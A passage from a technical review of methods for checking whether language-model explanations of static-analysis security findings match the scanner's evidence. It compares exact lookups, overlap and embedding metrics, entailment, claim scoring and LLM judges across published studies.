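In one example, the narrative gave a student's value for going out as 5 instead of 4, described weekend drinking as helpful when the table listed it as harmful, and swapped the importance of two inputs. A membership check could not find the wrong sign or the swapped ranks, because all the inputs are in the table. The field-by-field comparison found every error.

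The best design used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both writing and extraction. The evaluator reported 30 of 100 narratives as unfaithful in the first draft. This fell to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Adding another model to improve the text's flow undid most of this progress, leaving 25 or 28 unfaithful narratives, depending on the design. The added model's suggestions included moving related inputs next to each other, which changed their apparent rank, and reversing an effect that seemed to contradict common sense. A tool that polishes explanations of scanner findings should therefore check them for faithfulness after polishing.

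The extraction step was less reliable than the comparison. On the same 100 original narratives, the measured accuracy of the ranks ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the extracting model and the run. The texts were identical, so the differences came from extraction. Ranks were especially hard to extract when a narrative described several effects with words like "slightly" and "minor", and the evaluator then sometimes reported an error in a text that was arguably faithful.

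He and Martens tried to reduce these mistakes by having five models extract the fields and vote. With voting, the best design had one unfaithful narrative instead of three. The vote was still wrong in 18 cases across the Claude designs, and in four of those all five models had misread the text. Voting made most designs based on DeepSeek-V3.2 no better or worse, apparently because weaker models outvoted a good one.

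The fall from 30 to 3 counts only errors that the evaluator reported. He and Martens did not search for missed errors, because earlier work had found none. The evaluator also checks only rank, sign and value. One narrative about a football match attributes a team's 22 fouls to a likely "lack of discipline", but the table records only the fouls, not the reason for them. Like the claim that the web shop's attacker needs no login, this explanation is a plausible addition that no field covers.

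### Tracing names back to code

Research on code summaries had already combined extraction with exact lookup. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Entity Tracing Framework, which checks summaries of Java code. A parser, a program that breaks source code into its grammatical parts, lists the classes, functions and variables in the code. A language model lists the names mentioned in the summary, and a string comparison matches the two lists. A name without a match counts as ungrounded. For each name with a match, a language model checks whether the summary describes it correctly.

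That last step is necessary because an explanation can attach a false description to a real name. In one example, a function called `getJobID` takes a job name and only returns -1, but the summary said it connects to a database and looks up the job. Checking that the function's name appears in the code would not reveal that the database connection is invented.

The researchers tested the framework on 411 summaries by seven models; human annotators had labelled 130 of the summaries as hallucinated. With GPT-4o as the checking model, the framework classified whole summaries with an F1 of 0.73, averaged over hallucinated and sound summaries. When GPT-4o instead received the code and the complete summary and had to find the errors directly, its F1 was only 0.28. Breaking the text into names helped considerably, though the 0.73 depends on GPT-4o's judgements as well as the exact matching.

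Between 9% and 20% of the names had no match in the code, depending on the model that wrote the summary. Not all of these were errors. Maharaj and colleagues found that the framework also flagged accurate details that a model had added, the same kind of wrong rejection as `PreparedStatement` in the web shop. They also found that when a summary called a `PreparedStatement` object a "prepared statement", the extraction could miss it, so the description went unchecked.

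### How many errors contain something to look up

The web shop explanation is a favourable example for exact checks, because three of its four errors contain a name or a number. Errors in real explanations may be harder to look up. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) had three annotators review 300 summaries that three language models wrote of Python and Java functions. Of the factual errors, 14% were wrong names and 15% were wrong types, such as a text value described as a number. Another 35% were mistakes about what the code does, and 33% were irrelevant or unverifiable additions.

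A parser can check names and many types, so exact comparison with the source code might catch about 29% of these errors, plus any additions that mention a name not found in the code. A finding record has less to compare, usually only a few names along the trace and no types. The percentages come from code summaries by older models, so they are only a rough guide to explanations of scanner findings.

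A lookup can miss even errors about named things. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) examined Python code written by language models for library hallucinations, such as calls to functions that a library does not have. Based on a manual analysis, it estimates that static tools could detect at most 77% of them. The tools had difficulty where they had to infer the type of a value or follow the program's possible paths. The claim that nothing validates `id` in the web shop presents the same difficulty, because a tool can test it only by following the code from the request to the query.

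## What do similarity, entailment and claim-scoring measures detect?

Exact checks miss errors expressed in ordinary words, such as a false claim that "the program cleans the value first". Other measures compare the wording or meaning of whole texts, or test whether one text follows from another. Many come from research on translation and summarisation. Researchers still use BLEU (2002), ROUGE (2004), BERTScore (2020) and FActScore (2023) as baselines.

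No published study appears to have tested any of these measures on explanations of scanner findings. For a study of an early SAFE prototype, Johnson and colleagues chose to question users instead of calculating BLEU or ROUGE, because such metrics do not assess an explanation from its reader's perspective. The available evidence comes from related texts, such as code summaries, bug reports and code review comments.

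### Word overlap

BLEU and ROUGE compare a generated text with a reference, usually one that a person wrote. Both count shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. BLEU starts from the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It combines these shares, p₁ to p₄, for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b is below 1 if the generated text is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. ROUGE-N instead measures the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated text contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

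Suppose an expert's explanation of the web shop finding contains the sentence "The value passes through no check before the query". If a model writes "a check" instead of "no check", it reverses the meaning but changes only one of nine words. The shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the expert's sentence are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, which give a BLEU score of 0.60. The sentence "Nothing validates the input on its way to the database" is a sound paraphrase, but it shares no two-word sequence with the expert's sentence, so it scores 0.

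The reference can also contain facts that are missing from the evidence. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) give the example of a table that lists the drummer Michael Dahlquist's birthplace as Seattle but names no band. The reference describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. A sentence that puts him in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79 because it copies the structure of the reference, while an accurate sentence about a drummer from Seattle gets 0.73. In their dataset of biographies, 62% of the references contained information missing from the table. Expert explanations of scanner findings would probably have the same problem, since experts add consequences and repairs that the record lacks.

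Bae and colleagues compared 13 measures with human ratings of the factual consistency of code summaries. They report correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.02 on Python and 0.07 on Java for BLEU, and 0.04 and 0.17 for ROUGE-L. The test was demanding because the researchers had ChatGPT put at least one error into each long and otherwise plausible summary, but a faithfulness check has to find errors like these.

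### Embedding similarity

BERTScore is more tolerant of paraphrase. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text:

- Precision is the average similarity between each word of the generated text and its closest match in the reference.
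- Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and its closest match in the generated text.

F1 combines precision and recall. Comparing embeddings lets "validates" match "check", but it can also match related words that differ in meaning. Line numbers 31 and 34, for example, occur in nearly identical contexts, so their embeddings are likely to be close. One wrong number also hardly changes a score averaged over a whole paragraph.

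In Bae and colleagues' study, BERTScore had almost no correlation with human ratings of the Python summaries (0.005). In one example, a function converts a web address and returns the complete address, but the summary says it returns a list of the address's parts, among other errors. The summary's BERTScore was 0.81, while its human rating, converted to the same 0–1 range, was 0.60. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) also found that BERTScore was high for most of the generated code and summaries it examined, which makes it hard to choose a threshold that separates good output from bad.

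### Overlap with the record's fields

Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT for texts that describe structured data. It compares the generated text with the table as well as the reference. An n-gram earns full credit if it occurs in the reference. Otherwise, in the simplest version, its credit is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table. The average credit, combined over lengths one to four, is the entailed precision, E_p. Recall against the table is

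E_r(T) = (1/K) × Σ LCS(r_k, G) / |r_k|

where K is the number of fields, |r_k| is the number of words in field k, and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that the field and the generated text G share in the same order. PARENT ranks the Dahlquist sentences correctly, with 0.84 for the accurate one and 0.76 for the Grateful Dead.

A SARIF record also consists of fields, so PARENT suits scanner findings better than BLEU does. But like a membership check, it would miss the wrong source line in the web shop explanation. It could also give credit for an omitted fact. If the program splits `OrderDao.java:45` into a file name and a number, an explanation that mentions only `OrderDao.java:47` would match half of that field.

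Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, used PARENT to prepare training data for an error detector. They had the language model Mistral-7B rewrite 10,304 structured Mozilla bug reports as continuous paragraphs. Each report had separate fields for the steps to reproduce the bug, the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour. The researchers wanted to discard paragraphs that had lost this information, but the only available reference was a brief summary of each report. They therefore removed the reference from the recall part of the score:

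PARENT_table = 0.5 × E_p + 0.5 × E_r(T)

They also replaced PARENT's harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low whenever either is low, with a simple average. This makes the filter more lenient towards omissions. A paragraph with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2 scores 0.55 and passes their threshold of 0.50, although its harmonic mean is only 0.33. About three quarters of the paragraphs passed.

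The researchers then calculated how closely other measures followed the two versions of PARENT.

| Measure | Correlation with PARENT | Correlation with PARENT_table |
|---|---|---|
| Source recall | 0.787 | 0.735 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.675 | 0.643 |
| BLEU | 0.654 | 0.660 |
| Word-frequency similarity (TF-IDF) | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.504 | 0.471 |
| Reference recall | 0.251 | 0.222 |

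These correlations are with PARENT, not human judgement, so they cannot show which measure is best at finding errors. Source recall appears to be a component of PARENT, which would make the high correlation between them partly automatic, but Nirujan and colleagues take it as evidence that PARENT reflects how well a text preserves the report.

The individual cases are more informative. Nirujan and colleagues inspected paragraphs with a high BERTScore and a low PARENT_table score, and found that the text could stay close to the report's overall meaning while dropping or weakening details from its fields. If an explanation of the web shop finding omitted line 45, it would have the same problem, because it would still be about SQL injection in the same program.

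### Entailment

An entailment model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise. With the scanner's evidence as the premise, no human reference is necessary. *HalluScan* (2026) first finds the passage e_j that is most relevant to each claim c_j, then averages over the N claims:

Hallucination score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ P(e_j entails c_j)

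This formula has two weaknesses for scanner findings. The claim that `id` reaches `executeQuery` follows from the whole trace, so a model that receives only the most relevant step may reject it. The average can also hide a serious error. If seven claims each have a probability of 0.95 and the claim about the invented `sanitizeInput()` has 0.05, the hallucination score is only 0.16.

Entailment scores are also poor at detecting plausible additions, such as the claim that the web shop's attacker needs no login. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared entailment scores with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best score correlated at only 0.30 with the rating for overall faithfulness, and the weakest correlations were with the rating for unsupported claims.

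Developers have since trained small models for fact-checking. One of them, MiniCheck, was trained on synthetic documents in which a claim combines several facts from several sentences, according to *FaithLens* (2025). This training should help it check claims that depend on a whole trace. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses MiniCheck to compare each sentence of a summary with the entire source, and reports the share of sentences the source supports. By that method, the web shop explanation would score 0 out of 4 even if the model made no errors, because each of its four sentences contains something the record does not support.

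These models may not transfer from prose to code. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 2,015 answers to requests for code changes. The answers came from developers' real fixes, and a language model had inserted small errors into about half of them. MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, so it flagged practically every answer. Its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the four, but flagging every answer would give the same result. The other three had precisions of 0.50 to 0.53.

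According to Kovács and colleagues, the checkers mostly treated correct new code as unsupported because it was not in the repository, when they should have checked whether it followed from the request. An explanation that includes a code fix could cause the same false alarms.

Training on similar material helped considerably. Kovács and colleagues trained a small language model to mark the exact characters that the evidence does not support. It reached an F1 of 0.60 on the code answers, compared with 0.17 for an older detector trained on prose. On answers about the output of developer tools, such as failed tests and search results, it reached 0.72. Tool output is probably the closest of these inputs to a finding record, and the inserted errors included wrong line references and values. But the same procedure produced the training and test errors, so the model might do worse on natural errors.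 There appears to be no comparable test on logs, and *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of incident logs, uses an LLM judge.

### A test on natural errors

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, studied errors that models made on their own. They trained three models to write review comments and commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program. Two annotators labelled 1,596 of these texts and found hallucinations in 43–47% of the review comments and 14–22% of the commit messages. The study's definition of hallucination is broad and includes comments that contradict themselves or fail to review the code. The annotators could not decide on another 22–43% of the review comments, often because checking them required knowledge of the project.

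Some errors would be easy to catch by searching the code change, such as a comment that criticised a variable name that was not in it. A search would not easily catch the error in one commit message, which described a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the code added support for versions below 3. The number is in the code, but the message gets the condition wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested 26 measures, including BLEU, entailment and several based on the models' confidence. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best single measures reached 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages.

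BLEU and entailment both give higher scores to sound texts, so their published AUCs are below 0.5 and have to be subtracted from 1. For commit messages, this gives 0.65 for BLEU and 0.63 for entailment, slightly better than the reported best. For review comments, both are about 0.55. The entailment model compared each text with a human-written reference, so the result does not show how well entailment works when texts are compared with the code change.

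The 0.62 came from the similarity between the embeddings of the message and the code. Hallucinated messages tended to be more similar to the code than sound ones were, but a similarity check relies on the opposite pattern. The model whose review comments had the highest BLEU score also hallucinated most often.

Combining measures raised the AUC to 0.69 for review comments and 0.75 for commit messages. The combination for review comments also had an accuracy of 82.7%, but about 82% of the 440 comments in that analysis were hallucinated, so labelling every comment as a hallucination would have been almost as accurate.

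### Counting supported claims

FActScore and similar methods split a text into claims, check each one against the evidence and report the share that the evidence supports. This share is the claim precision:

Claim precision = supported claims / all claims

The record supports three of the eight claims in the web shop explanation, giving a claim precision of 3/8. Excluding the general advice to use `PreparedStatement` raises it to 3/7. If the evidence includes the CWE-89 entry, which supports the advice, the result is 4/8. For tasks with supplied evidence, the hallucination benchmark *HALoGEN* (2025) follows the strictest convention, counting any unsupported fact as a hallucination "even if factually correct", which gives 3/8.

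Precision also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. If it keeps "reads the request parameter `id` at `OrderController.java:34`" as one claim, the correct parameter no longer counts separately, and the precision falls from 3/8 to 2/7. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that claim-extraction models can omit or distort claims. If the extractor misses `sanitizeInput()`, the precision rises to 3/7 and the most dangerous error goes unchecked.

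Claim precision also takes no account of omissions. A second measure, coverage, uses a list of required facts:

Coverage = required facts stated correctly / all required facts

| Required fact in the record | Does the explanation state it? |
|---|---|
| Weakness type, SQL injection | Yes |
| Source expression, `request.getParameter("id")` | Yes |
| Source location, `OrderController.java:31` | No, it gives line 34 |
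| Call, `findOrder(id)` | No |
| Concatenation, `OrderDao.java:45` | No |
| Sink location, `OrderDao.java:47` | Yes |

The coverage is 3/6. Now suppose that each claim has its own sentence and an editor changes the explanation in one of three ways.

| Version | Claim precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3/8 | 3/6 |
| Correct line 34 to line 31 | 4/8 | 4/6 |
| Delete every doubtful sentence | 3/3 | 3/6 |
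| Keep only the weakness type | 1/1 | 1/6 |

Deleting the doubtful sentences produces perfect precision, but it tells the developer nothing new and removes the useful repair advice. Deletion also raises the F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, from 0.43 to 0.67. Correcting the line number helps the developer more but raises F1 only to 0.57. Precision and coverage are therefore more useful when reported separately.

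For code summaries, claim scoring correlates with human ratings much better than word overlap does. In Bae and colleagues' comparison, FActScore had an average correlation of 0.39 on Python and 0.36 on Java. Their own method, ReFEree, which checks each sentence for the four main kinds of error they had found in such summaries, reached 0.46 and 0.48. Neither the ratings nor ReFEree covers completeness. This gap may be large, because omissions can be more common than fabrications. When Nirujan and colleagues labelled summaries that Llama 3.2, a small model, had written of 80 bug reports, they found missing information in 47.9% of the labelled parts and fabricated content in 12.3%.

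Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, found a similar imbalance in reports about cyberattacks. They compared their language-model system with fixed templates that a program fills in from structured evidence. Gupta's study of VerityGate lacked this comparison. The templates' error rate was 5.2% for invented events but 22.5% for missing critical evidence.

DeepFaith's claim precision was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the templates. The templates' score is surprisingly low for text copied directly from the evidence, and Phan and colleagues do not explain it. Their matching program may have failed to recognise some supported claims. DeepFaith also has an advantage in this comparison because it regenerates any report whose claim precision is below 0.8. Phan and colleagues therefore used the same score to select DeepFaith's reports and to grade them, and they did not compare that score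 with human ratings.

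## Can a second language model judge whether an explanation is supported?

Claim precision and coverage both depend on deciding whether the evidence supports a claim. A membership check is enough for a line number, but not for a sentence like "The attacker does not need to log in". A general-purpose language model can serve as an LLM judge, which reads such a sentence alongside the evidence and judges whether it is supported.

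### Setting up a judge

The designer first chooses what evidence to give the judge. For the web shop explanation, the judge could receive only the finding record, or also the source files and the CWE-89 entry. As with claim precision, this choice determines whether the advice to use `PreparedStatement` counts as supported.

The judge can assess the whole explanation at once or each claim separately. Scoring the whole explanation takes less computation, but a developer cannot tell from a score of 2 out of 4 that `sanitizeInput()` is the problem. Separate verdicts make this clear if the program splits the explanation into claims correctly.

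The designer also needs a rule for when the judge's answer should lead to a rejection. If the judge scores from 0 to 4, the tool might reject anything above 0 or only scores of 3 and 4. Rejecting anything above 0 catches more errors but also causes more wrong rejections. The tool could set a finer threshold using the probability that the model assigns to the word "supported", but many providers do not return it. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude models have never returned such probabilities, and Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro.

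### Support and plausibility

Without the evidence, a judge can assess only whether an explanation sounds plausible. In a web application, a step called `sanitizeInput()` sounds plausible even if the code doesn't contain it. The GPT-4o judge in Gupta's study had no evidence to check against, and it often chose whichever explanation came first.

Other methods that work without evidence ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. These methods miss errors that the model repeats in every answer, such as an invented function called `sanitizeInput()`. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found that this failure is common. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers.

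Even a judge that has the evidence may check correctness instead of faithfulness, depending on how its prompt is worded. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human labels for 900 answers to general questions. The annotators did not count a true statement as a hallucination, even if it was missing from the reference. For most combinations of judge and answering model, replacing a prompt about faithfulness with one about correctness improved the judge's agreement with the annotators.

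In a faithfulness check on scanner explanations, the judge needs to be asked whether the scanner's record supports the explanation. If the prompt asks whether the explanation is "accurate", the judge may accept statements that are true of SQL injection in general but have no support in the record.

### HalluJudge

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on code-review comments that language models had written at the software company Atlassian. The evidence for each comment is a diff, the list of lines that a developer has added or removed, rather than a scanner finding. The errors can still resemble those in explanations of scanner findings. In one example, a comment warns of SQL injection, but the diff contains only a call to a user service run in the background, with no query.

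The study defines grounding for each claim cᵢ in a comment, given the diff D:

G(cᵢ) = 1 if some element of D directly supports cᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A comment counts as hallucinated if G is 0 for any of its claims, and a partly supported claim scores 0. If the finding record were the only evidence, the advice to use `PreparedStatement` would be enough to fail the web shop explanation.

The judge does not actually calculate G for each claim. It gives the whole comment a score from 0 (fully aligned with the diff) to 4 (completely misaligned) and a short reason. The researchers compared four prompting strategies:

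- The direct prompt contains only the task, the definition of misalignment and the scale.
- The few-shot prompt adds five worked examples, one for each score.
- The multi-step prompt tells the model to trace each claim to lines in the diff, look for conflicts and consider whether the diff gives enough context.
- The tree-of-thoughts prompt tells the model to argue that the comment is aligned, argue that it is misaligned, match each sentence to the diff and check the comment's scope. The model then decides which line of argument has the strongest evidence.

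The test set had 143 comments by Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5. Two annotators labelled each comment independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 32 comments misaligned and 111 aligned. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 served as judges.

| Strategy | Gemini 3: precision, recall, F1 | GPT-5.1: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.76 |
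| Direct | 0.83, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.77, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Multi-step | 0.81, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.73, 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.81, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.75, 0.64, 0.67 |

A direct judgement cost an average of $0.009 per comment with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. Tree of thoughts added $0.005 and $0.007, respectively. The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 0.85 and a cost of $0.009, but these figures come from different strategies. With Gemini 3, tree of thoughts reached an F1 of 0.85 at about $0.014 per comment, while direct judgement reached 0.82 at $0.009. Averaging the scores from all four strategies gave a lower F1 than tree of thoughts alone, so the strategies probably made many of the same mistakes.

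### What the 0.85 measures

The paper defines precision and recall for hallucinated comments, but some of the published values do not fit that definition. A judge that catches 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments has a recall of 0.84, and one that catches 28 has a recall of 0.88, so the published recall of 0.85 is impossible. In the few-shot row for GPT-5.1, a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64 should give an F1 of 0.69, but the paper reports 0.67.

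Both discrepancies disappear if the researchers calculated each measure separately for the aligned and misaligned comments, then averaged the results, weighted by the number of comments in each class. For example, a judge that caught 21 of the 32 misaligned comments and wrongly flagged 40 of the 111 aligned ones would get 0.75, 0.64 and 0.67. A simple average of the two classes cannot produce these figures.

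If the averages are weighted in this way, the results are less impressive than they look. A judge that called every comment aligned would catch no hallucinations, yet it would score 0.68 on weighted F1 and 0.78 on weighted recall. Weighted recall equals accuracy, so GPT-5.1, which scored 0.64 to 0.74, would have been right less often than this judge. Gemini 3 with tree of thoughts would still have beaten it. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues don't report results for each class separately, so readers cannot tell from the 0.85 how many of the 32 hallucinated comments their best judge missed.

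They also compared the judges' verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments in everyday use, of which 370 (66%) had received a thumbs-up. Of the comments the judges passed, 67–72% had a thumbs-up, barely more than the 66% overall. The judges flagged 35–47% of the liked comments. For Gemini 3 with the direct prompt, the published figures imply that filtering out the comments it flagged would have removed about 130 liked comments and about 80 disliked ones.

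A developer may give a thumbs-up to a useful suggestion that goes beyond what the diff supports, so the reactions are weak evidence of the judges' accuracy. They do show how much welcome advice a strict filter could remove.

### Locating the unsupported statement

A developer or a repair step also needs the judge to identify which statement is wrong. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four models to list and describe every error in a summary, given the source text. Their benchmark has 1,405 annotated summaries, 1,121 of them with at least one error. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.67. It missed about a third of the errors (recall 0.67), and about a third of the errors it reported were not real (precision 0.66). All four models date from 2024, so current models may do better.

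The prompt made a large difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average F1 from 0.46 to 0.60. Splitting the summary into single facts and checking each one gave 0.55, so claim-by-claim checking is not necessarily better than asking for a list of errors. A two-step prompt, which asked for individual errors only if the model first said the summary contained any, gave 0.54 because the models cleared too many faulty summaries in the first step.

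The errors that the models missed most often were true statements that the source did not contain. For example, one summary correctly named the asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft had landed, but the source mentioned only "an asteroid". When annotators replaced such details with false ones, such as the name of a different asteroid, the model detected 88.1% of the false versions. It had apparently compared the summaries with its own knowledge as well as with the source. A judge could accept the web shop's CVSS score of 9.8 for a similar reason, if that score often appeared with SQL injection in its training data.

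The models also reported facts missing from the summary as errors, even though the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. A scanner tool with this problem could reject a sound claim because of an omission. Measuring coverage separately would avoid confusing omissions with errors.

Human labels can also be wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent, with a language model suggesting possible errors, and found real errors in 128. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that the first annotators of medical texts also missed errors that later reviewers confirmed. Some of a judge's apparent false alarms may therefore be errors that the annotators overlooked.

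### Natural and inserted errors

*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that would also suit a scanner tool. One language model, the explainer, turns technical output into prose. A second, the verifier, checks the prose against the output and accepts or rejects it. The output came from SHAP and four other techniques that show what influenced a predictive model. Three open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters each served in both roles, and the researchers labelled the explanations by hand.

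The explainer gpt-oss:20b produced 940 explanations, 209 of which contained naturally occurring errors. The table compares how two verifiers and a rule that accepts everything performed on these explanations. The last column and the accept-everything row are calculated from the published counts.

| Verifier | Errors stopped | Sound explanations rejected | F1 for accepting sound explanations | F1 for catching errors |
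|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3:30b | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 96.9% | 89.0% |
| deepseek-r1:14b | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 86.4% | 7.5% |
| Accept everything | 0 of 209 | 0 of 731 | 87.5% | 0% |

The paper reports only the first kind of F1. By that measure, deepseek-r1:14b looks respectable, although it let through 200 of the 209 faulty explanations and scored lower than a rule that checks nothing. The qwen3:30b verifier was far better. (The paper's text credits it with stopping 164 errors, but 182 is the number that fits the totals in its table.)

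The researchers also made faulty explanations on purpose, for example by swapping two inputs, reversing an effect, leaving out an input or adding an invented statement. The published scores are consistent with a set of 30 explanations that all contained an error. Every verifier caught a larger share of the inserted errors than of the natural ones.

| Verifier | Inserted errors caught | Natural errors caught, by explainer |
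|---|---|---|
| qwen3:30b | 100% | 78% and 87% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 97% | 77% and 90% |
| deepseek-r1:14b | 40% | 2% and 4% |

A judge tested only on inserted errors may therefore miss a larger share of errors in practice than in the test. The set of inserted errors was small, but the gap appears with all three models.

After a rejection, the explainer received the verifier's reason and tried again, up to ten times. In a test with 65 faulty explanations, the verifier eventually accepted a revision in at least 63 cases for every pair of models. Acceptance does not mean that a revision was free of errors, and a lenient verifier would accept more revisions.

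### Judges from the second half of 2026

Newer models still make many mistakes when they judge support. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 495 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets, instructing it to judge each claim only from the evidence provided. Its balanced accuracy across the datasets was 73.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims the model accepted and the share of unsupported claims it rejected.

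GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14%). The published counts imply that it also rejected 79 of the 297 supported ones (27%). If one rejected claim were enough to fail an explanation and the errors were independent, an explanation with five claims, all supported, would have a 79% chance of being wrongly failed. More reasoning raised balanced accuracy only slightly, to 74.1%.

The same study tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Its balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3%, but it accepted 23% of the unsupported claims. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. The better choice depends on whether a tool must stop false statements or only needs good average accuracy.

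High agreement with human raters can also be misleading when errors are rare. *EJAI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data centres and environmental justice. Human raters marked 9.5% of a sample of 185 claims as unsupported, while GPT-4o flagged 3.8% and GPT-6 Astra 13.5%. GPT-4o agreed with the humans 90.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 88.6% between the humans themselves. But a judge that flagged nothing would match about 90.5% of the human labels. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge called all 105 descriptions in a sample faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 and missed all three inaccurate ones.

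Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that called everything faithful, both are 102/105, so κ is 0.

Of these studies, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest to scanner records. The researchers had models turn structured facts into sentences, and compared model judges' ratings with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human ratings. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.78 on the examples used to refine the judge's prompt and 0.76 on new ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro's kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.35, even though the researchers had refined the prompt with that model.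 A judge's agreement with humans on the examples used to refine its prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict its agreement on new ones.

The judge Kimi K3 rated texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than the humans did, and texts about deliberately false facts 0.16 points higher. As in the summary benchmark, a model may be more lenient when a text agrees with its own knowledge.

Using a small model as the judge saves money but risks inaccurate judgments. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), small Qwen models prompted as judges had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.73, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42, worse than chance. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of such models as they read the text scored 0.88 to 0.89. This method requires labelled training examples and access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually do not provide.

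### Biases and how to reduce them

Much of the research on biased judges has a model pick the better of two answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether irrelevant changes alter the choice. They subtracted the verdicts that also changed when they repeated the same prompt. Swapping the order of the answers then changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two older judges.

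The newer judges still showed other biases. They tended to reject the better answer after the researchers rewrote it in an emotional tone or added an invented citation. It may be reasonable to penalize an invented citation, and the study did not test real ones.

Position bias matters when a judge chooses the better of two drafts, but not when it checks one explanation against one record. Running the comparison in both orders reveals the bias, while repeating it in the same order does not. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured one position.

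Judges may also favour text they wrote. Mermigkis and colleagues therefore never let a model verify its own explanations. In HalluJudge, however, some of the comments that GPT-5.1 judged were written by the closely related GPT-5.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that neither using a panel of models nor reversing the order removes a bias that all the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found signs of such shared biases. Some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every judge, while others changed almost none. An exact check of names, line numbers and scores does not depend on tone or a model's memory. Running it first leaves the judge to assess only the claims that a lookup cannot settle.

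## Do the checks work equally well on different kinds of input?

The detection results so far come from inputs as different as code changes, bug reports and tables of predictions, and they may not carry over from one kind of scanner finding to another. An exact check can compare several locations in a data-flow trace, but a free-text bug report may have no fixed fields to compare. The input also affects how often the model makes errors, so a single precision or F1 score mixes the model's error rate with the check's ability to detect errors.

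### Error rate and detectability

Let e be the share of claims that are false, r the check's recall (also called sensitivity) and w the share of sound claims that it wrongly rejects. Then

Precision = e × r / (e × r + (1 − e) × w)

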